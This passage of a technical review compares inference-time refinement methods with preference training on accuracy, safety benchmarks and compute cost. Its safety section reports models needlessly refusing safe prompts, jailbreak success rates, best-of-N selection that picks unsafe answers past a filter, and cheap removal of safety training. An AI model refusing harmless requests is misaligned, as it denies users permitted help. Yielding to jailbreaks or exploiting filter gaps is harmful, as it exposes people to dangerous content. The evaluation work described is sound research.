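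Much of the disagreement between Zhang and colleagues and Karan and Du, though not all of it, comes from their different baselines. For ordinary sampling, Karan and Du used a temperature of 1, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 and also excluded the least likely tokens. Power sampling gained 25.2 points on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of them. Measured from low temperature, power sampling recovered about 61% of GRPO's gain on that model and 70% on Qwen2.5-7B. For the three models Zhang and colleagues tested, it recovered 18%, 19% and 27%, measured from their ordinary sampling.

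The reinforcement learning may also have taught the two models different things. On MATH500, Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote only slightly longer answers than its pretrained version, 671 tokens against 600. On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3,248 tokens before reinforcement learning and 6,504 after. Sharpening may reproduce a better choice among ordinary solutions more easily than a tendency to write answers twice as long.

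Long answers are also harder for the sampler. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072 but kept 16 blocks and 10 attempts per block. If the blocks divide the limit evenly, each set of 10 attempts has to cover 512 tokens instead of 192. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a method that favours probable text may be prone to it.

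Zhang and colleagues then replaced the 4-billion-parameter pretrained model's tokens with those of its trained version wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on the 120 AIME problems. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. As with nudging, a few tokens account for most of the difference, but a trained model has to choose them. Here that model was as large as the pretrained one and ran at every step, so the method saves no training.

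### Sampling or just selection?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether these methods sample from the power distribution. In their tests, the Markov chain behaved like a search that accepts almost any text more probable than its current one and then gets stuck. In Power-SMC, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the 64 candidates were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. By the end of an answer, the surviving candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them.

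They therefore tried a simpler method with no sampling theory behind it. The model writes 16 answers at low temperature, and every 64 tokens the system keeps the four most probable partial answers and copies them. With the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0 on MATH500, against 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for low temperature alone. Selecting probable text therefore explains nearly all of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature on this test. On GPQA, Power-SMC gained little over low temperature, scoring 31.9 against 31.4.

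Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. This made the pretrained model's answers far too short, which can happen because the power distribution increases the advantage that short answers already have. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 50-token answer is about 194 times as likely as a particular 100-token answer. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about 1.4 billion. The existing samplers avoid the problem because they don't reach their target distribution, so better sampling could make a pretrained model's answers worse.

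The same training worked on Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, with the best scores of any method tested, 78.4 on MATH500 and 41.0 on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues think instruction tuning helps by starting the model off with sensible answer lengths.

Their results also allow a direct comparison of the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | MATH500, pretrained | MATH500, tuned | GPQA, pretrained | GPQA, tuned |
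|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 28.6 | 35.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 31.9 | 35.8 |

On MATH500, the pretrained model with Power-SMC scores close to the tuned model giving one ordinary answer. When both use Power-SMC, the tuned model leads by 6.3 points, just outside the margin of error. Sharpening removes most of the 34-point gap between the models, and most of that reduction comes from low temperature, which adds almost no computation.

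### Where the pretrained model starts ahead

On some tasks, a pretrained model does at least as well as its instruction-tuned version. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition in which models answer factual questions from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. The system using the pretrained Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, scored 0.684. The best system using the tuned version, in its normal chat format, scored 0.568.

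The prompt for the pretrained model contains no instructions. It lists a few completed statements, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", and ends with an unfinished one. The system draws 64 to 256 completions and keeps the answers that recur, which takes extra computation but no reward model or critique.

Some of the 0.116 lead comes from the different prompts and procedures. When Khalil and Mourad ran the same system on both versions of four models, the pretrained version led by 0.085 for two sizes of Gemma 3 and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and the two versions of Gemma 2 tied. The loss therefore seems to depend on how a developer tunes the model, not on tuning as such.

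Tuning made Gemma 3 less likely to give the correct fact at least once in a handful of samples. On 100 questions about areas, the pretrained model did so for 95% of questions and the tuned model for only 69%. The reverse is true of open-ended requests, where the pretrained model rarely produces a good answer.

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) found a similar trade-off by keeping only part of the change that instruction tuning makes to a model's weights. Models often learned best from examples in the prompt when they kept about 50% to 60% of the change, but their AlpacaEval win rates were usually highest when they kept all of it.

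## Safety behaviour under refinement

Most of the results so far measure how much judges like an answer or whether it is correct. A refined model could match an aligned one on both measures and still be less safe, because a clear, detailed answer to a dangerous request can look helpful. Li and colleagues therefore also tested TPO on two safety benchmarks, BeaverTails and XSTest.

### What BeaverTails and XSTest measure

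*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset for safety research. It contains safety labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs and 361,903 expert comparisons that treat helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Instructions for a crime, for example, can be both helpful and harmful.

Li and colleagues used BeaverTails questions but, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately, report the average score from FsfairX, TPO's main reward model. A higher score could mean a more considerate refusal, or a more useful answer to a question the model should have declined. A safety classifier would measure harm more directly. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that checks answers against 14 categories of unsafe content.

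XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and whether it wrongly answers 200 unsafe prompts. One version of Llama 2, for example, refused a safe prompt asking how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* (2023) attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words, and reports that system prompts (standing instructions from the operator) change this behaviour only inconsistently.

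Li and colleagues used a separate classifier, WildGuard, to label each response as a refusal or an answer. The XSTest score is the percentage of prompts the model handles correctly, so it doesn't show which mistake is more common. A score of 90% means 45 mistakes on 450 prompts, which could all be needless refusals or all be answers to unsafe prompts.

### TPO's safety scores

Higher is better in both columns:

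| Model | BeaverTails (average reward) | XSTest (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −7.2 | 87.8 |
| SFT with TPO, guided by FsfairX | −4.8 | 90.4 |
| SFT with TPO, guided by the Tülu 3 reward model | −4.1 | 89.8 |
| SFT with TPO, 5 rounds of 20, guided by FsfairX | −4.1 | 89.6 |
| DPO | −6.7 | 89.8 |
| Instruct | −6.4 | 88.7 |
| Instruct with TPO | −3.6 | 89.6 |
| Mistral Small | −5.2 | 87.1 |
| Mistral Small with TPO | −3.4 | 90.7 |

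On BeaverTails, TPO raises the SFT model's score well above Instruct's. As on HH-RLHF, these scores are circular except in the row guided by the Tülu 3 reward model, where the gain is 3.1 points. That gain is in general preference, which may or may not include safety.

The XSTest scores are independent of the reward model, and they change little. The SFT model's best result is 2.6 points above its starting score, or about 12 more prompts out of 450. The margin of error on that difference is about ±4.1 points if the results are uncorrelated and ±2.9 if their correlation is 0.5, so the gain could be due to chance. The refined model's lead over Instruct could also be due to chance. All three starting models improved slightly, which is some evidence that TPO doesn't make them worse at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones.

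Mo and colleagues ran the same two tests in their 4-bit experiment:

| Model (4-bit) | BeaverTails (average reward) | XSTest (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −10.07 | 75.2 |
| SFT with TPO, 5 rounds | −6.53 | 76.6 |
| SFT with TSAN, 5 rounds | −6.45 | 78.8 |
| DPO | −7.30 | 64.1 |
| Instruct | −7.50 | 69.2 |
| Instruct with TSAN, 5 rounds | −6.44 | 81.7 |

Before refinement, the SFT model beat Instruct on XSTest by 6.0 points, just outside the margin of error. TPO added only 1.4 points, so refinement doesn't explain most of the refined model's lead over Instruct. TSAN raised Instruct's score by 12.5 points, putting it slightly ahead of the SFT model with TSAN. Among newer tuned models, TSAN raised Qwen-3-Plus from 75.1 to 81.9, but neither TPO nor TSAN clearly changed the score of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

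The three unrefined models also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The SFT model has by far the lowest BeaverTails reward but the highest XSTest accuracy, possibly because FsfairX gives low scores to short refusals. The baseline scores in this rerun are suspiciously low, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat the BeaverTails reward as a measure of safety.

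### How safe the starting model already was

About 12% of the prompts in the Tülu 3 SFT data concern safety or when to refuse. When Lambert and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without those prompts, it averaged 74.7 on six safety tests instead of 93.1, while most other skills stayed about the same. Three other SFT models of that size, trained on different data, scored between 43.5 and 70.7. An "unaligned" SFT model can therefore be very cautious or quite unsafe, depending on its training data, and Li and colleagues tested TPO only on a cautious one.

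These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models, in percent. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 DPO | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 91.1 | 94.9 | 87.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.8 | 97.8 | 80.6 |
| WildGuardTest (plain and adversarial requests) | 99.1 | 99.2 | 81.3 |
| WildJailbreakTest (adversarial requests) | 88.6 | 86.3 | 59.2 |
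| JailbreakTrigger (jailbreaks) | 95.3 | 87.0 | 71.0 |
| Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 93.7 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| Average | 94.4 | 89.0 | 76.5 |

The unrefined SFT model beats Instruct on every test. Its XSTest score here is higher than any Li and colleagues report for TPO. The two teams' scores for the same SFT checkpoint differ by 3.3 points, more than TPO's largest gain for that model.

DPO improved the XSTest score but made the model much easier to jailbreak. Most of the fall in the average comes from a 24.7-point drop on Do-Anything-Now. Refinement might preserve the SFT model's resistance to jailbreaks because it doesn't change the weights, but it might weaken that resistance if the reward model scores helpful answers above refusals. Li and colleagues did not run these jailbreak tests, so their results don't show which happens.

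### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, tested a method, LARA, that scores helpfulness and harm separately. A reward model r scores helpfulness and a cost model c scores harm, with higher costs for more harmful answers. The aim is to maximise the RLHF objective, with r as the reward, while keeping the average of c(x,y) at or below a limit τ. A standard technique for problems with such limits, the method of Lagrange multipliers, turns the two scores into one:

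r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)

The weight λ sets how much helpfulness score is subtracted for each unit of harm. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness score of 2 and a harm score of 3, and another scores 1 and −1. With λ at 0, the first answer has the higher total, 2 against 1. The choice switches to the second answer once λ passes 0.25, and at λ = 0.6 the totals are 0.2 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

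Developers often set such a weight by trial and error. LARA calculates it from the limit:

1. The starting model writes 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and both models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the system reweights the answers towards the RLHF target, with r − λc as the reward, and calculates the average harm score.
3. If the average is above the limit, the system tries a larger λ; if it is below, a smaller one. This search works because raising λ can never raise the average harm score under the target.
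4. The system repeats the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and uses the 97.5th percentile of the results, as a precaution against error.

The resampling takes about two minutes. Best-of-N, or another inference method, then uses the combined score in place of the ordinary reward. Chittepu and colleagues tried several limits with best-of-20 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Harm limit τ | Weight λ | Average harm score |
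|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | limit not achievable |

The method met every limit down to −4.50, but at −4.50 the weight was so large that helpfulness hardly counted. The starting model could not reach a limit of −5.00, which is another instance of the coverage problem.

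The limits are hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons, which don't fix a common zero point across prompts. They set the limit at −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen. An average can also look safe when most answers are harmless but a few are severely harmful, a weakness they acknowledge. The calibrated weight may be wrong if real users' requests differ from the calibration prompts.

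### Comparison with safety fine-tuning

In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They compared best-of-20 with two methods that train the weights, Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with the same kind of harm limit, and SafeDPO, which adapts DPO to include safety. All the methods used BeaverTails preference data, so this comparison is closer than the one between TPO and Instruct.

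Public reward and cost models rated the Llama answers to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. Best-of-20 with the calculated weight of 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, even though best-of-20 generates 20 answers to every question. With the weight at zero, best-of-20 chose highly harmful answers. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only slightly less harmful.

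Chittepu and colleagues also tested methods that use the scores to steer each token. The resulting answers were less harmful than the SFT model's but also less helpful, which is consistent with the difficulty of judging an incomplete answer.

GPT-4o-mini, rating the same answers from 1 to 10, also put Safe-RLHF first and best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO. But its ratings for best-of-20 hardly changed with the weight, even when it was zero. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of quality. Its two ratings correlated at 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the public models. Their explanation is plausible, but the public models may also share biases with the models that selected the answers. Human ratings would help show how much of the measured reduction in harm is real.

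### More samples can find more harmful answers

Another approach is to filter out unsafe answers and choose the most helpful of the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens when the filter makes mistakes. They sampled 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from a tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a reward model to choose from the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe.

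With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With a Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Both used the same answers, filter and safety labels, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers. Beaver comes from the Safe-RLHF project, which trains its reward model on helpfulness alone, and this may explain why it more often ranked unsafe answers highest.

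In just 1.6% of cases, the final choice was unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. In the other unsafe cases, a safe answer had passed but scored lower than the unsafe one. As with other overrated answers, the risk of choosing an unsafe answer can grow quickly with N. If 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, best-of-100 returns one of them at least 63% of the time.

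Wachi and colleagues also tried a filtered version of the pessimistic method described earlier. It limited the damage with Beaver, but with Skywork it chose unsafe answers more often than best-of-N (8.7% against 6.8%). They suspect that methods which revise answers repeatedly could exploit a filter's mistakes more than independent sampling does, though they did not test this. In TPO, for example, advice to add detail could make a partly harmful answer worse.

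More elaborate search does not necessarily help either. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter tuned Llama model against a strong jailbreak. At a similar compute budget, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with best-of-N and 70% to 80% of the time with two tree-search methods. Tree search explores many partial answers, and scoring them used much of the budget. The paper's own method needs less compute for this because it scores all possible next tokens at once, and it outperformed best-of-N.

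### Who controls the protection

Safety training changes the weights, so its effects remain wherever the model runs. Refinement makes answers safer only while the operator runs the reward model and the selection procedure. Anyone with a copy of the weights can skip both, and a company could reduce the number of samples to save money. Removing or reducing refinement would probably matter little for the Tülu 3 SFT model, because most of its caution comes from SFT. It would matter much more for a model that depended on refinement to avoid harmful answers.

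Safety training can also be removed. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for $0.20 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Removing refinement is even easier because it requires no training.

An advantage of keeping the protection outside the weights, for example in a reward model, is that an operator can update it without retraining the main model. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) points out that retraining is expensive and may not keep up with new jailbreaks. It proposes a separate system that blocks clearly dangerous requests and adds safety information to the others before the main model answers.

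The same flexibility lets an operator replace a cautious reward model with one that ignores or even rewards harm. Chittepu and colleagues' result with a weight of zero shows how much this can matter. Training on a bad reward model can also produce a harmful language model, but the developer can test it before release. With refinement, a new reward model can quickly change the system's behaviour, so the operator needs to repeat the safety tests after every change of reward model.

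## The compute bill and the break-even point

Preference training uses compute once, while refinement uses extra compute on every question. Li and colleagues compared the two with an open-source tool that counts arithmetic operations. They estimated that training their 70-billion-parameter DPO model took 72,840 PFLOP, and that answering one query with TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOP. They describe the second figure as less than 0.01% of the first, but it is 0.013%. More importantly, they compare a single query with a training run that benefits every later query.

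It is more useful to ask how many queries it takes for refinement to use more compute than training would have:

break-even volume = training compute / (compute per refined query − compute per ordinary answer)

The formula subtracts an ordinary answer because the DPO model also has to answer each question. Without that subtraction, the break-even volume is 72,840 / 9.3, or about 7,800 queries. At 2 operations per parameter per token, an ordinary answer that fills TPO's 4,096-token limit takes 0.57 PFLOP, and subtracting it raises the volume to about 8,300. Li and colleagues did not publish a break-even volume. All break-even volumes in this section are estimates based on published figures and the rule of thumb for counting operations.

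A service that answers 10,000 queries a day would pass the break-even point of 8,300 queries on its first day, while someone who asks 20 questions a day would take more than a year. Research can also use up the compute saved by skipping training. Li and colleagues' six benchmarks contain 3,455 prompts, so running standard TPO on all of them once takes about 32,000 PFLOP, 44% of the compute used to train the DPO model.

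Training the DPO model also took fairly little compute in absolute terms. Its 72,840 PFLOP would take about 51 hours on one chip that sustains 0.4 PFLOP per second, a plausible rate for training on Nvidia's H100.

### Rebuilding the training and query totals

Li and colleagues based the training total on 64,000 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 131 million tokens in all. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training takes 55,000 PFLOP, well below the published 72,840. The difference probably comes from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model that DPO compares with the model being trained. The copy also processes each answer, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token and brings the total to 73,400 PFLOP, within 1% of the published figure.

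This match suggests that the published total includes only one answer per training pair, although DPO trains on both. Including the second answer doubles the total, unless the 2,048 tokens were meant to cover both. The total also seems to leave out the compute used to make the pairs. Li and colleagues sampled five answers to every training prompt and scored them with a reward model. At full length, the sampling takes about 92,000 PFLOP, more than the published total for training, and the scoring takes about 10,000 PFLOP.

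The published figure of 9.3 PFLOP per refined query is enough for about 16 passes of 4,096 tokens, but standard TPO makes 19 calls to the language model, which would take 10.9 PFLOP at that length. The figure also seems to omit the reward model, which adds about 1 PFLOP for scoring 15 full-length answers.

The table adds these corrections one at a time, keeping the published 9.3 PFLOP for the language model's part of the query until the last row:

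| What the estimate includes | Training (PFLOP) | Extra per query (PFLOP) | Break-even (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals only | 72,840 | 9.3 | 7,800 |
| Subtracting an ordinary answer | 72,840 | 8.7 | 8,300 |
| Adding the second answer in each pair | 145,700 | 8.7 | 16,700 |
| Adding the sampling of five answers per prompt | 237,400 | 8.7 | 27,200 |
| Adding reward-model scoring on both sides | 247,900 | 9.7 | 25,500 |
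| Replacing maximum lengths with realistic ones | 69,400 | 2.2 | 31,000 |

The last row assumes questions of 100 tokens, answers of 500, and critiques and advice of 300 each, which roughly matches the published examples. Each training prompt then takes about 1.1 PFLOP, of which 0.67 is for training on the two answers, 0.36 for sampling and 0.05 for scoring. For a refined query, the model reads and writes about 15,600 tokens, including the earlier answers it rereads before each critique. With scoring, this takes 2.3 PFLOP.

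Realistic lengths reduce both totals, but the query total falls more because Li and colleagues allowed each query call twice as many tokens as a training example. The break-even volume therefore rises to about 31,000 queries, nearly four times the estimate from the published totals. The corrections favour refinement, but a busy service would still reach this volume in days.

A larger training run also raises the break-even volume. Li and colleagues left Meta's Instruct model out of their calculation because Meta has not published enough detail about its post-training. Lambert and colleagues used about 334,000 pairs to train their stronger 70-billion-parameter DPO model. At the published compute per pair, that training would take 380,000 PFLOP, and the break-even volume would be about 44,000. But refinement with standard TPO did not match that model on AlpacaEval, so the extra training compute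 also produced better answers.

### Who pays for the reward model

Li and colleagues used the same reward model for both routes, so the compute for training it cancels out of the comparison. If a developer already had labelled pairs and could run DPO on them directly, only refinement would need a reward model, and its training compute would count against refinement.

FsfairX, which has 8 billion parameters, learned from about 700,000 pairs. At 600 tokens per question and answer, training it would have taken about 40,000 PFLOP. Running DPO on 64,000 existing pairs of the same length would take about 43,000. If a developer had to train FsfairX just for refinement, that would use up most of the compute saved by skipping DPO, and about 1,200 queries would use up the rest. This comparison is unfavourable to refinement because FsfairX learned from 11 times as many pairs as DPO would use. Training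 a reward model of the same size on the same 64,000 pairs would take less than 4,000 PFLOP.

Anyone can download FsfairX, so a developer who is happy with its preferences doesn't have to train it. The training compute matters for developers who want preferences that no public reward model represents.

### Wider searches and merged answers

More refinement uses up the training saving sooner. These estimates use the published 72,840 PFLOP for training and leave out reward-model scoring:

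| Method | Calls to the language model | Extra per query (PFLOP) | Break-even (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | 19 | 8.7 | 8,300 |
| TPO, 5 rounds of 20 | 130 | 63 | 1,150 |
| TSAN, published figure | not stated | 11.2 | 6,500 |
| TSAN, 3 rounds | 28 | 15.5 | 4,700 |
| Best-of-60 | 60 | 33.8 | 2,200 |

Scaling the published 9.3 PFLOP by the number of calls gives an estimate of about 64 PFLOP per query for the larger TPO setting. Running this setting once on the six benchmarks would take about 220,000 PFLOP, three times the published compute for training the DPO model.

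Mo and colleagues used the same counting tool for TSAN, their method for merging several good answers. They report 11.78 PFLOP per query, or 0.016% of DPO training. This is 27% more than TPO, though they call the difference marginal. The figure probably understates the compute behind their benchmark results, because it equals about 20 full-length passes, which fits two rounds of TSAN, and they ran three or five. Three rounds would take about 16 PFLOP. Five would take about 25, which would lower the break-even volume to about 3,000 queries.

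Best-of-60 uses almost four times as much extra compute as standard TPO. TPO did at least as well in the direct comparison, so it seems to use compute more efficiently on that model, although users wait longer for the result.

### The bill for QAlign

Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training on 271,000 pairs takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 17,500 PFLOP. The total is lower than Li and colleagues' because the model has 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Faria and Smith state that their graphs of error against compute leave out this training, so the graphs understate the DPO model's compute, while Li and colleagues' comparison has the opposite bias.

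Faria and Smith do not give the total compute for 1,024 samples per question. Each step after the first rewrites half an answer on average, so a chain of that length with 500-token answers generates about 256,000 tokens, which takes 4.1 PFLOP. Scoring roughly doubles this, to about 8.2 PFLOP per question.

The break-even volume depends on how the DPO model answers:

- If it gives one ordinary answer, QAlign has used more compute after about 2,100 questions.
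- If it takes a majority vote over 64 answers, the break-even volume is about 2,300.
- If it votes over 1,024 answers, as in the experiment, both methods take about 8.2 PFLOP per question, so QAlign keeps its training saving indefinitely.

The third case matches the published comparison, but an operator might not use the DPO model that way. Majority voting with the DPO model stops improving before QAlign does, so an operator could draw fewer samples and lose little accuracy.

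The break-even volume also depends on answer length. Faria and Smith mention one budget for school mathematics, 2⁸ × 10¹²·⁵⁶ operations, which would be enough for 256 answers of about 230 tokens each if it counts only generation. With answers that short, the break-even volume against a single DPO answer would rise to about 4,700.

These estimates exclude the compute used to train the reward model. The reward model has the same number of parameters as the DPO model and was trained on the same pairs, so training it takes nearly as much compute. The main saving comes from not needing a reference model. If a developer had to train the reward model first, QAlign would lose its compute advantage over a single DPO answer after roughly 500 to 700 questions.

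### Waiting time, memory and scoring

An operation often takes longer during generation than during training. In training, the chips process all the tokens of an answer together, but in generation they must produce one token before starting the next, and each step requires reading all the model's weights from memory. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight, that is 140 gigabytes per step. A server can use each read for many answers by generating them at once, which makes wide searches more efficient than one would expect from their operation counts. If generation still took four times as long per operation as training, the break-even volume would fall from 8,300 queries to about 2,100 when measured in chip time.

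More hardware lets an operator serve more users, but each response still has to wait for seven sequential steps with standard TPO or 1,024 with QAlign. QAlign can therefore be too slow for live conversation even where its compute is affordable.

Refinement needs less memory than training. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For 70 billion parameters, that is about 1.1 terabytes, before adding DPO's reference model. Refinement needs 140 gigabytes for the same model, plus space for the reward model and the text in progress. An organisation may therefore be able to run refinement on hardware that could not train the model.

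The reward model adds time and memory of its own. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured both on a single Nvidia RTX A6000, using 64 candidate answers per query. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the candidates, and four reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored them:

| Stage | Time for 64 candidates | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short answers | 0.65 seconds | about 40 GiB |
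| Scoring with a large reward model (average of four) | 2.38 seconds | 20.6 GiB |
| Scoring with a very small ranking model | 0.0001 seconds | 0.93 GiB |

Scoring took almost four times as long as writing the short answers. One reason is that the reward model has to reread the question and the user's profile with every candidate, while the language model can read them once for all 64. Another is that the language model ran on a faster serving system than the reward models. Writing long answers took about 11 seconds, so scoring would probably be a smaller share of the total for the open-ended requests that TPO handles.

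The small ranking model has 2.8 million parameters and is so fast because it uses the language model's internal representations of the question, the user's profile and the answer instead of processing the text itself. In the test system, computing these representations in a separate pass took another 0.13 seconds. Ma and colleagues say an operator could avoid this pass by saving the representations during generation. Even with the pass, choosing an answer was about 18 times faster than with a large reward model.

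The task was to write in a particular user's style, and answers were scored by word overlap with what the user had written. The small model chose better answers than all four general reward models on nine datasets. This doesn't show that it could judge helpfulness or safety, because it had learned from the same kind of overlap scores. A large reward model trained for the task did better than the small model. The small model also requires access to the language model's internal states, which most commercial providers don't offer.

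### When each route is cheaper

The break-even volume applies separately to each set of preferences. Suppose a company has 100 customers who each want a differently aligned 70-billion-parameter model and each send 1,000 queries. By the published totals, training 100 DPO models takes 7.3 million PFLOP. Refining all 100,000 queries adds about 870,000 PFLOP to the compute needed to answer them normally, which is about one-eighth as much as training. If all 100,000 queries shared one set of preferences, the company would need only one DPO model, and training it would take about one-twelfth as much compute as refinement.

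The same reasoning applies to preferences that change over time. If a company revised its preferences every month, refinement would use less compute than retraining from scratch each time, as long as the service received fewer than about 8,300 queries a month, or roughly 275 a day. Frequent changes favor refinement only if updating the reward model takes little compute.

A user may be unable to train a model with closed weights, in which case there is no break-even point to calculate. Hosseini and colleagues give this lack of access as one reason to align models at inference time. The user then pays the provider for each call, so the practical aim is to make as few calls as possible.

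Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, do this by filtering prompts before the expensive model answers. Their method, HIA, works as follows:

1. The user sets a target for each quality that matters, such as how long or complex the answer should be.
2. A small language model writes several versions of the user's prompt.
3. Small reward models predict how close the answer to each version would come to the targets, without seeing an answer.
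4. The large model answers only the most promising versions, often just one or two.
5. Ordinary reward models score these answers, and the system returns the one closest to the targets.

HIA came closer to the targets than best-of-N and two other search methods on two sets of real prompts when every method made the same number of calls to the large model. Nakamura and colleagues treat the compute used by the small models as negligible, which is reasonable when each call to the large model takes a lot of compute. They call the method tuning-free because it doesn't change the large model's weights, but someone still has to train the models that predict the scores.

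Making fewer calls greatly raises the break-even volume. If a similar method could match the DPO model with only two full-length answers from the 70-billion-parameter SFT model, each query would need the compute of one extra answer, or 0.57 PFLOP, and the break-even volume would be about 127,000 queries, not counting the small models' compute. No published experiment shows that two answers are enough.

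Training is also starting to take less compute. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) presents COALA, a preference-training method, and reports that it is competitive with existing methods while using significantly less time, memory and compute. If such a method cut training compute by 90% and produced an equally good model, the break-even volume for TPO would fall from 8,300 to 830.

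Most research on this trade-off concerns ability rather than preferences. In 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that extra compute at inference can help more than making a model larger. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a related choice in a simplified mathematical model, where a developer can use a budget for more training examples or for more candidates per question. Drawing more candidates works better when the reward closely matches the true standard and the task is easy enough. Otherwise, more training can be better. This fits the results for best-of-N, where a poor reward model or poor coverage limited the benefit of more samples. Compute alone therefore can't settle the choice, since the option that uses less of it may give worse answers.

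### Training on refined answers

A developer can also use refinement to produce good answers, then train the model to give them directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues did this in *HelpSteer3* with refined answers to about 22,000 prompts, and the model's single answers became about as good as best-of-16.

Refining 22,000 answers with standard TPO would take about 205,000 PFLOP, and supervised fine-tuning on the results, at up to 2,048 tokens each, would take another 19,000 PFLOP. Together, the two steps would break even with refining every future answer after about 25,600 queries. The break-even volume is always a little above the number of training prompts because most of the compute goes into refining the training answers.

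A service that already refines its answers would break even much sooner if it has permission to keep those answers and train on them. The only new compute is the 19,000 PFLOP for fine-tuning, which it would recover after about 2,200 queries. An operator could begin with refinement while traffic is low and preferences are still changing, then train on the stored answers once both have settled. The fine-tuned model might not match the refined answers on new kinds of question, and it would also learn the reward model's mistakes, such as the invented details in some TPO rewrites.

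Li and colleagues' DPO model was trained with this approach, using the best and worst of five sampled answers. BoNBoN, a 2024 method from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, applies the approach more explicitly by training a model so that one sample approximates the result of best-of-N.

Another option is to train a second network that adjusts the main model for each prompt. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Inference-time methods for these models can take several minutes per image because they repeatedly calculate how to raise the reward. The second network learns to produce a small set of weight changes suited to the prompt and the unfinished image. It can do so at every step, at a few key steps, or only once at the start, which takes the least compute. Xie and colleagues report better results than earlier alignment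 methods on two families of image models. The approach keeps some of refinement's ability to adapt to each prompt, but it requires training, and they did not test it on language models.

### Training with the inference method in view

Ordinary training optimizes the quality of a model's single answers, which can be wasteful if the operator plans to draw many answers and choose among them. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) adapts the training to the method the operator will use at inference.

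For example, suppose the system draws N answers and succeeds if at least one is correct, a measure called pass@N. If each answer is correct with probability p, the new method multiplies the usual weight update for each example in supervised fine-tuning by

w = N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 64, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets about 72% of the usual update. A problem it solves 10% of the time gets less than 1% of the usual update, because 64 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. Training therefore concentrates on problems the system would otherwise fail. Calculating w adds almost no compute.

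Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH problems. These are the percentages of problems solved at least once:

| Training | 1 sample | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
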